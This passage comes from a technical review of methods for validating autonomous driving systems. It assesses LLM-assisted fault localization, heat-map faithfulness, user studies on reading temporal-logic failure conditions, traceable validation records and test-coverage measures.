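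Newer tools look for the faulty code. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, present HINT, which uses a language model to propose which of Apollo's modules went wrong. HINT then uses the recorded messages to check whether the module's inputs can account for its output and whether the car's later behaviour fits the proposal, and it drops proposals that the messages contradict. Finally, it compares the module's documented behaviour with what its code does.

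HINT is meant for bugs like one that made Apollo wait behind a nearly stationary car that it had room to pass. The planner was working correctly from a bad prediction, because one faulty condition in the prediction module, which has over 29,000 lines of code, had thrown out the correct path for the other car. On real bugs, HINT placed the right class of code among its top five suggestions in 77.8% of cases. It saves time by using a record of the failure instead of rerunning the simulation, but it is easier to rule out a wrong explanation from a record than to confirm a right one. The obvious way to confirm an explanation is to correct the suspected code and rerun the failure.

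Experts can disagree about whether a diagnosis is right even when they know the repair. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to analyse 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The person who reports an incident often adds a guess about its cause, and in early trials a single model tended to adopt that guess. The method therefore has several models investigate each incident separately and gives the guess to only one of them. It ranks an explanation higher if several models reach it.

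This system named the faulty file in one of its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 incidents. A single model did so in 8, at about a ninth of the cost, so the system's advantage is small and uncertain. Two experts compared the explanations with the known repairs. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 incidents, and the other did so in only 4. In 3 incidents the system found the right file but neither expert accepted any of its explanations, so finding the right code doesn't prove that the explanation is correct.

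### Are heat maps faithful?

Some heat maps show how the network's output changes when a program alters a few pixels of the image at a time. Others, such as attention maps, are computed from values inside the network. SEDE produces this second kind with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and divides the credit for it among the neurons of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer.

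A map is faithful if the highlighted regions determined the output. People tend to believe a map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves, but this match is not evidence that the map is faithful. An attention map can be unfaithful because a network can give a region a high attention weight at one stage and make little use of it later. The direct evidence from driving is limited. *Attentional Bottleneck* includes maps that missed the true cause of the car's behaviour, and *DRIVE* showed only that its maps affected the network's output on average.

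Even a faithful heat map can mislead, because it shows which part of the image influenced the network's output but not which property of that part mattered. A bright patch over the red truck would fit an error caused by the truck's colour, shape or position. This is a good reason to use heat maps only to group failures, as SEDE does. The explanation then comes from the simulator settings and can be tested with new images.

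Testers can settle such doubts by intervening, for instance by repainting the truck grey in the simulator and checking whether the braking estimate falls. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) shows what controls such a test needs, although it explains decisions by past training experiences rather than heat maps. Its simple driving agent stores learned values in a table, so the researchers can delete an experience from the training log, replay the rest exactly and see whether the decision changes.

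They examined 47 decisions taken shortly before another version of the agent failed. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences, or only the penalties attached to them, made the agent choose the other version's action. Changing a single experience, such as one earlier run off the road, was often enough. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice, but this control is easy to pass because most entries in a table are irrelevant to any given decision. A harder control removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same situation. This changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where it was possible, so the bad experiences were not always the only ones that mattered.

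For the truck, an easy control is to repaint a distant building, and a harder one is to repaint another vehicle of similar size and distance that the map does not highlight. If repainting the truck changes the estimate and repainting the controls does not, the map was right about the truck. If repainting the truck changes nothing, the map may still be right, because a second red object could be enough to trigger the brakes alone, so testers then have to repaint both. It is better to swap the truck for a grey one than to cover it with a black rectangle, since the network may react to the rectangle simply because it is unfamiliar.

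### From one failure to a family of tests: Bug2Scenario

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the process of turning failures into new tests. It starts with failures that DriveFuzz, a driving fuzzer, found in Autoware, the open-source driving system that Txt2Sce also tested. The aim is to give engineers tests they can rerun after each software update to check whether a known fault remains.

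1. **Evidence.** The tool collects the scenario, the label from the failure test (collision, red-light violation, leaving the lane or getting stuck) and recordings from just before the failure, including the car's speed, its braking, nearby objects and its planned route.
2. **Explanation.** A language model describes how the failure came about and states what it is unsure of.
3. **Root-cause pattern.** The tool turns this into a record with four entries: who and what took part, how they interacted, what the visible failure was, and what every new test must keep. For a collision, a pattern might say that a vehicle partly blocks the route, the car enters the area of conflict without slowing enough and hits it, and new tests must keep a vehicle near the route. Anything the evidence doesn't support goes into a separate list of uncertainties.
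4. **Variants.** The language model proposes changes to the other road users, the route, puddles or the weather. It writes no coordinates.
5. **Construction.** Fixed rules turn each proposal into a file that the simulator can run. They reject missing values instead of letting the language model invent them, and check that vehicles start on the road and that the route is drivable.
6. **Execution.** Autoware drives the new scenario in the CARLA simulator.
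7. **Grading.** People compare the video and recordings with the pattern. They grade the mechanism as strictly preserved, partial or borderline, or not preserved.

If no variant of a failure gets the top grade, the results go back to the language model for another attempt. The language model therefore never grades its own proposals.

The grading is necessary because two runs labeled "collision" may share only the impact. Suppose a car hits a van because it reacts late. In a variant with a puddle, the car reacts promptly but slides into the van. If engineers repair the late reaction, the variant still ends in a collision, and they may conclude that the repair failed. They could also make the worse mistake of believing the late reaction is fixed when the variant passes only because an unrelated update improved grip control.

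In Cao and colleagues' main comparison, 94 of 180 variants triggered some failure label, but the graders confirmed the original mechanism in only 65. The labels are not fully reliable either, since a manual check of 169 DriveFuzz failures led to different labels for 13 of them.

### How much the root-cause pattern helped

For comparison, Cao and colleagues gave the same six language models only a summary of each scenario and its failure label. Each model proposed one variant for each of 30 failures, and the researchers built and simulated both sets of proposals in the same way.

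| Out of 180 variants | Bug2Scenario | Plain language model | Difference (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly preserved | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) | 6.7 | 0.104 |
| Strictly preserved or borderline | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) | 10.6 | 0.011 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the broader result is significant but the strict one is not. However, the broader measure is less useful for regression testing because it includes at least five variants that triggered no failure, since only 94 variants triggered one.

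Both p-values are probably too low, because the test treats the 180 pairs of variants as independent when they come from only 30 failures, each used six times. The two doctoral students who took part in the grading had to make difficult judgements, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed or whether they knew which method had produced a variant. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, report high agreement between the people who labelled their crashes.

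The result for collisions is also weaker than the averages. Bug2Scenario strictly preserved 11.1% of variants of collision failures, 4.2 percentage points less than the plain language model. That difference is about three of the 72 variants per method, too few to show that the pattern does harm. But the study offers no evidence that the pattern improves strict preservation for collisions, the failures that matter most.

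Even a clear advantage would not have shown that the pattern caused it, because the plain language model received neither the pattern nor the recordings from just before the failure. A fairer comparison would give that model the recordings but not the pattern.

Bug2Scenario looks useful as a source of candidates for people to review, but the figures don't support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that it "produces reliable ADS [autonomous driving system] regression assets". Nearly two-thirds of the variants did not strictly preserve the mechanism, so an engineer can't use them unchecked. The tool did produce at least one strictly preserved variant for 21 of the 30 failures, and feedback added three more. All three came in the first two rounds of feedback, and the 72 variants in the next two rounds added none. The study doesn't show that feedback caused the three additional successes, because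 it had no comparison with the same number of fresh attempts without feedback.

A more basic limitation is that the graders compare each variant with a pattern that begins as a language model's explanation of the failure. If that explanation is wrong, a variant can match the pattern and still test the wrong thing. A few controlled reruns of the original failure, like those in ROCAS, would test the pattern before anyone builds more tests from it.

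### A worked example: two reruns and three new tests

In this invented example, an automated car is overtaking a lorry in the rain at 30 metres per second. A van hidden by the lorry cuts in 16 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second. The car starts to brake 0.9 seconds later, at 6 metres per second squared, and hits the van. By the braking formula, it needed a gap of 17.3 metres to avoid the van. With its usual reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it would have needed only 13.3 metres.

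A language model given the record attributes the late reaction to the rain. A heat map seems to support this explanation because it highlights the spray around the van.

In the first rerun, the engineers remove the rain and spray from the sensor data but leave the road wet so that braking doesn't change. The car again takes 0.9 seconds to brake and hits the van, so rain was not needed for the failure.

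In the second rerun, they put the rain back and remove the lorry, keeping the van on the same path. The car now brakes after 0.5 seconds and stops closing in with 2.7 metres to spare, so the lorry was necessary for the failure.

Judging by the recorded messages, the likely cause is the tracking software, which confirms a new object only after following it for 0.4 seconds. It usually confirms a vehicle while that vehicle is still in its own lane, but here the lorry hid the van until the van crossed the line. The revised explanation is that the car reacts up to 0.4 seconds late to any vehicle that comes into view at the last moment. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car should hit such a vehicle at any gap below 17.3 metres.

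The engineers write three tests, each with a result that would count against this explanation:

| New test | Prediction | What the opposite result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A motorcycle comes out from behind a bus on a dry day, with the same gap and speeds | Collision | The type of vehicle or the weather matters after all |
| The van is visible for 0.3 seconds before it cuts in | The car reacts in 0.6 seconds and misses it by 1.7 metres | Tracking doesn't account for the whole delay |
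| The car follows a van at 20 metres per second, and the van changes lanes to reveal a stopped car 47 metres ahead | Collision, because the car needs 51.3 metres instead of 43.3 | The delay affects only vehicles that cut in |

If all three predictions hold, the engineers can shorten the confirmation time and run the tests again. The motorcycle and the stopped car should no longer cause collisions, and the autonomous car should still miss the van. The engineers also need to repeat some ordinary drives, because software that confirms objects sooner may mistake reflections for objects and brake.

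## Whether people can use the explanations

An engineer who misreads a failure condition will build the wrong tests from it, however accurate the condition is. Corso and Kochenderfer used "interpretable" in their paper's title, as did DeCastro and colleagues, but neither team tested its formulas on readers. This is normal in research on temporal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such formulas as interpretable, and found that none had tested them on anyone except the authors.

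### Judging whether rules are safe

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, including specialists in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). The participants judged sets of STL rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. For each of 30 starting positions, participants saw a set of rules and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them. They earned extra money for correct answers.

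An invented example shows why this is difficult. The rules require the agent to reach the flag within 20 steps and always keep away from red agents. The agent could obey both rules by reaching the flag and staying there, but it would never win. People can easily picture the agent fetching the flag and walking home, which also obeys the rules, so they notice this problem only if they look for a plan that fails.

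Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%. Half of the rule sets were valid, meaning they guaranteed a win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Many participants tended to accept rules as valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. In safety work, this acceptance bias is worse than random error because most of the mistakes involve accepting unsafe rules.

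Each set of rules appeared as a formula, as indented lines of English, or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but neither the format nor the length of the rules made a significant difference to their accuracy, though all the rules were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. The 13 participants who knew the subject best were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The group is small, but this result is a reason not to treat an expert's confidence as a check on a formula.

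### Practice with examples

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results through active learning, in which people work through examples instead of only reading. Each of 55 participants judged ten sets of rules for a similar game. This time there were two possible answers: the agent always wins, or it can lose.

A control group only read the rules. Two other groups also had to draw routes for the agent. Each route had to obey the set of rules being judged, and participants had to draw three winning routes before accepting the set or one losing route before rejecting it. In one of these groups, software checked each route and gave feedback.

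| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% on average, so the overall accuracy of 65% ± 15% is less of an improvement on the earlier 45% than it appears. The figures also exclude eight people who gave up.

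Drawing routes took longer, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. With about 14 people left in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 16 percentage points or more, so drawing routes may still improve accuracy a little.

Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to obey. But even people who wrongly accepted a faulty set of rules had often drawn routes that obeyed it, because three winning routes can't show that every route the rules allow will win. One participant looked for losing routes instead, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such routes, or having software show them routes that only just satisfy the rules.

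In this experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the acceptance bias may depend on the task. Siu and colleagues did find a similar bias when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of students and researchers.

### Common misreadings

That earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), examined linear temporal logic (LTL). Like STL, LTL uses "always" and "eventually", but it applies them to true-or-false statements at numbered steps instead of measurements over time. Two of the researchers had the idea for the study at a talk, when they noticed a mistake in a roboticist's introduction to LTL that the speaker and the rest of the audience missed.

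Students on a logic course made errors in 23% to 24% of their translations from LTL into English, and researchers who had used LTL made errors in 15%. Translating from English into LTL was harder, with error rates of 47% for the students and 28% for the researchers.

A formula that doesn't begin with "always" applies only to the start of a run, but many readers applied it throughout, and many writers left out an "always" that they needed. Another common mistake was to overlook that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, which half of the students in one survey and nine of 11 in another missed. These mistakes are a good reason to keep a vocabulary for failure conditions small. Corso and Kochenderfer's grammar leaves little room for either, because it has no "until" and puts "always" or "eventually" in front of every condition on a run.

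In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also measured how well people check a single run against a formula. Some of their questions used a version of LTL for runs that end, as simulated runs do.

| Share of wrong answers | Students new to LTL | Students after lectures | Researchers, mostly at a specialist meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
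| Checking a run against a formula | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Describing a formula in English | 48% | 16% | 20% |
| Writing a formula | 66% | 25% | 34% |

The groups answered different questions, so the table can't show whether the students really outperformed the researchers. Within each group, though, checking a run was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest.

### How far these results apply to failure conditions

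To use a failure condition, an engineer mostly has to check runs against it. For example, if the car fails when an oncoming driver signals a turn but drives straight on, the engineer has to recognise whether a new run fits that description and, if it does, expect a collision. The capture-the-flag players had a much harder task, because they had to consider every plan that the rules allowed. The accuracies of 45% and 65% are therefore poor estimates of how well engineers would read a failure condition.

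Engineers face the harder task again when they ask whether a condition is complete. To decide whether the formula covers every way a misleading signal can cause a crash, they have to think about runs they have not seen.

The acceptance bias could also carry over. If an engineer reads that the signal caused the crash and then watches two crashes with a misleading signal, neither crash could contradict the explanation. These experiments suggest that some engineers might miss even an obvious fault, such as Gaaloul and colleagues' rule that a car is safe when it is close to the vehicle ahead.

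None of the researchers who developed readable failure conditions, from Corso and Kochenderfer to Gaaloul and colleagues, measured whether people understood them. Experts scored Gaaloul and colleagues' repaired rules but did not have to predict anything from them.

### Evidence from engineers and plain language

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled this gap. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) presents readable conditions for avoiding a failure, such as the lead car's acceleration staying at or above −0.5 for the first five seconds, as a way to help engineers understand. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) evaluates its method by the number of simulation runs needed to find an explanation. That number matters for a team's budget, but an explanation found in few runs can still confuse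 its reader.

The closest experiment with engineers is an older one, reported in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023). It had 13 participants at Bosch who already knew some formal methods. They looked for contradictions between a system's specification and those of its components. They first used the raw output of a model checker, a program that searches for violations of a specification, and later used an explanation in structured English with the faulty states highlighted.

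| Number of participants, out of 13 | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Also gave the right reason | 4 | 11 |
| Also gave the right repair | 4 | 9 |

The last two rows include people who found only some of the inconsistent specifications.

These results are encouraging, especially since the raw output described a simple airbag system and the explanation described a more complex power-steering system. But everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for part of the gain, and the study had no control group to measure that effect. The explanation also named the inconsistent specifications, so the engineers could answer the first question largely by copying them out. Most importantly, the explanation was correct, so the study can't show whether the engineers would have noticed a wrong one.

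Studies of plain-language diagnoses usually rely on the opinions of experts or users. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that summarises why a software test failed. Three experts judged it successful on 64 of 71 failures, and developers rated it "not helpful" in 5.8% of cases. This is good evidence that developers like the tool and that it is usually right, but it doesn't show how often they believe it when it is wrong.

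The incidents with Volvo's mining trucks suggest that a timeline of events can be useful even when the explanation fails. Seegers and colleagues gave their two experts a timeline of each incident as well as possible causes. In 8 of the 12 incidents, both experts judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area. In two of those 8, neither expert accepted any of the suggested causes.

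Translating a formula into ordinary English can also introduce ambiguity. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a gearbox requirement that whenever the speed is above 50, the engine speed should be below 3,000 "in three time units". This could mean within three units or exactly three units later, and a test might pass under one reading and fail under the other. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates formulas back into English and has an automated judge score the result. In one example, the judge gave a translation 40 out of 100 for its time limits, and the system withheld it. This check can catch bad translations, but people may still misread an accurate one.

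Explanations improved measured understanding in a study of potential passengers of automated cars. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), people who received prepared explanations had a median score of 65 on questions about driving scenarios, compared with 57 for people who received none. Test engineers start with more knowledge and need more detail, so the gain might be larger or smaller for them.

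### A study that would settle the question

A validation team could test its explanations with about 24 engineers and 12 failures whose causes it has already confirmed by rerunning simulations. Each engineer would see four failures as recordings alone, four as recordings with a formula, and four as recordings with a plain-language sentence. The team would rotate the formats so that each failure appears equally often in all three. This would avoid the main weakness of the Bosch study, in which the format changed together with the system.

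In the main task, the engineers would predict whether the car will crash in each of six new scenarios per failure. *ReShap* (2026) describes a similar task, in which people read a game-playing agent's policy and work out what the agent will do next. Three of the six scenarios would end in a crash, so that answering "crash" every time scores 50%. Some scenarios should lie just inside or outside the failure condition, and others should change only irrelevant details, such as the colour of a car.

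Half of the formulas and sentences should be wrong. The engineers would know that some are wrong, but not how many. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that separated errors about what a car was doing from errors about why. For test engineers, the useful errors are about why, since the recording would quickly expose a false account of what happened. For the left turn with the misleading signal, the sentences could be:

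| Version | The car turns into the path of an oncoming vehicle that … |
|---|---|
| Correct | signals a turn but drives straight on |
| Wrong cause | speeds up after the car has started to turn |
| Too narrow | signals a turn but drives straight on in the rain |
| Reversed | drives straight on without signalling |

After making their predictions, the engineers could request up to three simulation runs of their own design. They would then accept or reject the explanation. The runs they chose would show whether they look for evidence against an explanation or only repeat the crash.

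The team should report separately how many wrong explanations the engineers accepted and how many correct ones they rejected. A single accuracy score would hide a bias toward accepting explanations, because an engineer who accepted every one would still score 50%. The team should also record the time taken and the engineers' confidence in each answer.

The main comparison would be between predictions made with a correct sentence and those made from recordings alone. If the engineers' gains in accuracy have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 24 engineers are enough to detect an average gain of about 12 points. A smaller gain might not justify the work of producing the sentences unless they also save time.

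If correct explanations improve predictions but engineers also accept most of the wrong ones, the team can still use the explanations. Before anyone changes the software based on an explanation, however, the team should require a rerun that could contradict it.

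## Building a traceable validation record and judging its coverage

A traceable validation record links the event that suggested a test to the test run, the software version used and the safety claim that the test supports. Engineers who watched a rerun may be convinced that they have found the cause of a crash, but an outside assessor who wants to rely on that finding a year later must be able to locate the run, repeat it with the same software and see which claim depends on it.

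### How explanations connect the steps

In their 2024 review, Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that testers can use explanations to find the causal factors in a scenario, then vary those factors to make new scenarios. In the invented crash with a van hidden by a lorry, the causal factor was a vehicle that came into view at the last moment. Varying it produced a test with a motorcycle behind a bus and another with a stopped car ahead of a van.

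The review describes this proposal in one sentence and reports no experiment on it. Before testers build a family of tests around a factor, they have to rerun the failure without that factor, as the engineers did with the rain and the lorry. Bug2Scenario generates new tests from an explanation without this check.

The review's own framework, SafeX, doesn't provide the missing links. It places an "explainable monitoring system" between a car and its users. While the car drives, this system answers users' questions and checks the output of each software module, for example by using a decision tree to verify a neural network's plans. Kuznietsov and colleagues build SafeX from the four uses of explainable AI other than validation. They conclude that it can incorporate all five, but their description of it doesn't include validation.

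The pipeline from source event to safety claim therefore combines methods that different researchers published separately. The results for the individual methods don't show how well they would work together.

### One record from start to finish

The following record completes the van example. All its entries are invented. In the formulas, *v* is the closing speed in metres per second, the gap is in metres, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

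| Link | Entry | Who must be able to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Source event | Driving log 412, 14:07:31. A van pulls out from in front of a lorry, 24 m ahead of the recording car and 8 m/s slower. Gentle braking is enough. | The assessor, from the original recording |
| Logical scenario | Car at 28 to 33 m/s, closing speed 4 to 12 m/s, gap 10 to 40 m, van hidden until it crosses the line. No log contains a gap under 20 m, so those values are extrapolated. | Scenario engineers and the assessor |
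| Failing run | Run 7731: speeds 30 and 20 m/s, gap 16 m, rain, collision. Software 8.2, simulator 5.1, random seed 90417. | Anyone with access to both versions |
| Validity checks | The van's motion is possible. The crash recurs in five of five reruns and in a second simulator. The human driver model crashes too, but the car's usual reaction time would have prevented the collision. | A simulation specialist who didn't run the search |
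| Failure condition | A vehicle first appears at the lane line, and the gap is less than 0.9*v* + *v*²/12. | Test engineers, with new runs on both sides of the limit |
| Cause | The tracking software takes 0.4 s to confirm a new object. Removing the lorry prevents the crash, and removing the rain doesn't. | Perception engineers and the assessor, from recorded messages and reruns |
| Fix | Software 8.3 confirms an object after 0.1 s. | Developers, from the code, and the assessor, from the version installed in the car |
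| Repeat tests | The van, the motorcycle and the stopped car no longer cause collisions. In 60 new runs above the new limit, the car never crashes. In 200 hours of ordinary driving, it never brakes for a reflection. | The assessor, by repeating a sample |
| Safety claim | Software 8.3 avoids a vehicle that appears at the lane line and holds its speed, if the gap exceeds 0.6*v* + *v*²/12 and the closing speed is 4 to 12 m/s. | The approval authority |

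An assessor can use the claim to choose a case that the company never ran. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the limit is 10.1 metres, so the car should avoid a van that appears 11 metres ahead. If it crashes, the claim is false, however accurate the other entries are. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance that would let assessors choose confirmatory tests based on a manufacturer's system description, safety concept and safety claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, *ADS* (2026), these tests could take place in simulation and could lie inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain.

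The record also shows an assessor how much evidence supports the claim. Sixty runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, so "avoids" is too strong a word. Two hundred hours without false braking are also compatible with up to about 1.5 false alarms per 100 hours, which could cause more crashes than the fix prevents. The company could run more tests or state these limits in the claim.

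The fix is also incomplete. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car still crashes at gaps between 13.3 and 14.3 metres, where its usual reaction time would be enough to avoid a crash. Engineers should record this as an open fault. Otherwise the next team may see the fault marked "fixed" and stop investigating it.

The validity entry needs the same detail. The engineers gave a reason for overriding the driver model, and an outsider can disagree with that reason only if the record includes it.

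When the company releases software 8.4, the source event and the logical scenario remain usable. The run, the condition and the repeat tests depend on the software, so engineers have to redo them before they apply the old claim to the new version. A new simulator version also requires some reruns.

For most of these checks, the assessor can run the software without reading its code. The cause of a failure is harder to verify from outside, because the evidence includes messages between modules. If a single neural network turns camera images into driving commands, there may be no tracking module and no such messages. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan told the UN drafting group that its concerns about such systems included poor reproducibility and difficult root-cause analysis. For these cars, the record might have to stop at a condition that engineers have confirmed by experiment,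 with no explanation of the mechanism inside the network.

### Four parts of coverage

Even a complete record of one failure covers only a small part of what the car must handle. Tests built from explanations also tend to stay close to failures engineers already know. Coverage measures how much of the relevant range of situations the whole set of tests has exercised.

Another Commission proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), names four items for evaluating coverage and adds that no single one is enough. Applied to the van record, they give this picture:

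| Item | Covered by the van record | Examples of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Motorway, rain, dry daylight | Night, fog, snow |
| Scenario types | Hidden vehicle cuts in, stopped vehicle comes into view | Merging, roadworks, a vehicle driving the wrong way |
| Required behaviours | Detecting a hazard and braking | Changing lanes to avoid it, giving way to an ambulance |
| Traffic rules | Keeping a safe distance | Speed limits, lane closures |

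The proposal also mentions how the items depend on one another, and covering these dependencies takes many more tests. Suppose a plan lists five scenario types, four weather conditions, four behaviours and three traffic rules, all of which can be combined. Five tests are enough to include each item once, but testing each scenario type in each weather condition takes at least 20, and testing every combination takes 240.

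Combinations matter because a test set can include freeways and city-street construction zones without including a construction zone on a freeway. That combination led to one of Waymo's 2026 recalls.

Coverage can also miss failures if the categories are too wide. If a plan has a category for gaps of 10 to 20 metres, one run at 19 metres marks it as covered. Software 8.2 would have passed that run at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, although it crashed at 16 metres. Failure conditions show where the car's behaviour changes, so engineers can use them to improve the categories. After finding the van crash, they could split this category at 13.3 and 17.3 metres and test each part.

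### Counting only valid evidence

A test can also fail to exercise what the tester requested. An engineer might ask a simulator for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get cars in daylight. This is a particular risk with world models, neural networks that generate the surroundings as the car drives and respond to what it does. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, published in August, propose a way to count the evidence from such simulators. They keep three quantities apart:

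- requested coverage: the categories that the tester asked for
- realised coverage: the categories that occurred in the runs
- valid coverage: the categories for which at least one run provides usable evidence

If a tester requests 20 categories, 17 occur and 12 have valid evidence, realised coverage is 85% and valid coverage is 60%. The tester needs better control of the simulator to produce the three categories that did not occur (15%), and more usable runs to get valid evidence for the five that occurred without it (25%).

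WM-Cov labels each run to show whether it is usable. Valid runs may end in a failure, a dangerous situation or an uneventful drive, and all three count towards coverage. A repeated failure counts only once when testers measure variety. Runs don't count if the requested conditions never appeared or if the result was an artefact, such as an emergency stop because two pieces of the simulated road were not connected. Each run's record has eleven fields, including the software tested, the random seed or source, the requested and realised conditions, the outcome and the reason for the label. These fields cover the first half of the van record well, but none is for a cause, a fix or a repeat test.

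Testers may stop when, over a recent batch of runs, all of the following hold:

- valid coverage has almost stopped growing
- few or no new valid failure modes have appeared
- the estimated failure probability has a narrow enough uncertainty range
- artefacts are below a set share, and no required category has an unresolved gap

The testers choose the thresholds, so they should fix them before they see any results.

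In one experiment, Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 events from a traffic simulator. They classified 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 690 as artefacts. A team that counted every failure-like event would have reported 920 failures, three-quarters of them false. The researchers then compared ways to select 100 events for further use:

| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid runs |
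|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Most realistic | 15.0% | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov found almost as many valid failures as the search for high risk, with more than twice the coverage. More than half of the runs selected for coverage alone were unusable.

The absence of artefacts is unsurprising, because WM-Cov's selection score penalises runs already labelled as artefacts. The totals also suggest that a much simpler rule would have worked here. The pool contains 230 collisions and 989 hard-braking events, matching the numbers of valid failures and other events. If all the valid failures were collisions, counting only collisions would have removed every artefact, but also the 299 valid dangerous situations.

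The researchers tested the stopping rule separately on a pool they built to imitate a world model's output. WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs and selected no artefacts. Selecting for coverage alone took 109 runs, some of them unusable, but reached higher coverage. A stronger trial would continue past the stopping point and count the failure modes the rule had missed. A failure mode that appears in 1% of runs has a 52% chance of being absent from 66 runs drawn at random.

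The researchers also used an actual world-model simulator, DriveArena, with two driving systems and six descriptions of weather and traffic. Of 360 requested runs, 304 finished and 56 were only partly complete. The completion rate depended on the driving system and the length of the run. One system completed all 90 of its five-second runs, while the other completed only 58 of its 90 runs at 7.5 seconds. In one set of 15 requests, the driving system never responded, so those runs could have been mistaken for safe ones. In a check on other routes, 74 of 80 runs finished. These figures don't show whether the requested rain or fog appeared in the images, and the researchers did not evaluate that separately.

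WM-Cov's weakest point is its labels. In a check of 141 events, the labels compared agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. None of the disagreement was about artefacts, and most of it was about which failures were duplicates. The number of distinct failures depends on that judgement, and the decision to stop testing can depend on it too. Teams would need a much clearer definition of a duplicate before an outsider could rely on the stopping point. Cui and colleagues state that their evidence doesn't establish that any amount of testing is sufficient for safety.

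### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

Joseph Sifakis, a winner of the 2007 Turing Award, argued in an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai that the robotaxi industry has no scientific way to prove its cars safe (Xiao, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, 2026). An American company had claimed 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, and Sifakis called such a claim technically meaningless.

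He objects partly because anyone citing simulated miles needs to show how they relate to real ones and describe the weather, the roads and the vehicle. By the 3/*n* rule, ten billion failure-free simulated miles would put the crash rate below 0.3 per billion miles only if they were a representative sample of real driving by the same car.

More basically, he argues that engineers need a coverage criterion, a theory that lets them show they have tested all possible dangerous situations. He considers this theory mature for conventional software but missing for automated cars. Without it, he says, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

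The first part is hard to dispute, since a billion miles on an empty road could leave every category in a test plan uncovered. A complete criterion is hard to find, even outside driving. Programmers can check that their tests have run every branch of a program, but a branch that works for one input can fail for another.

Sifakis, Li and colleagues found that driving systems failed easier versions of tests they had passed, so there is little justification for marking a whole category as covered after one run. This weakens coverage claims based on WM-Cov's categories as much as those based on mileage.

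Sifakis suggests dividing driving into manoeuvres, about 15 by his estimate, and verifying each one before turning to the harder problem of combinations. There are 210 possible sequences of just two different manoeuvres. Since June he has advised the ride-hailing company Cao Cao Mobility, whose plan starts with one part of the task, picking up and dropping off passengers. The company wants to expand from about a hundred robotaxis to 100,000 by 2030, so he is not a neutral critic of its competitors' methods, but his argument doesn't depend on his ties to the company.

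### The case for safety cases and monitoring

According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the new UN regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach doesn't require a complete coverage criterion. Even if nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, a manufacturer can combine several kinds of evidence, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and watch for situations the tests missed.

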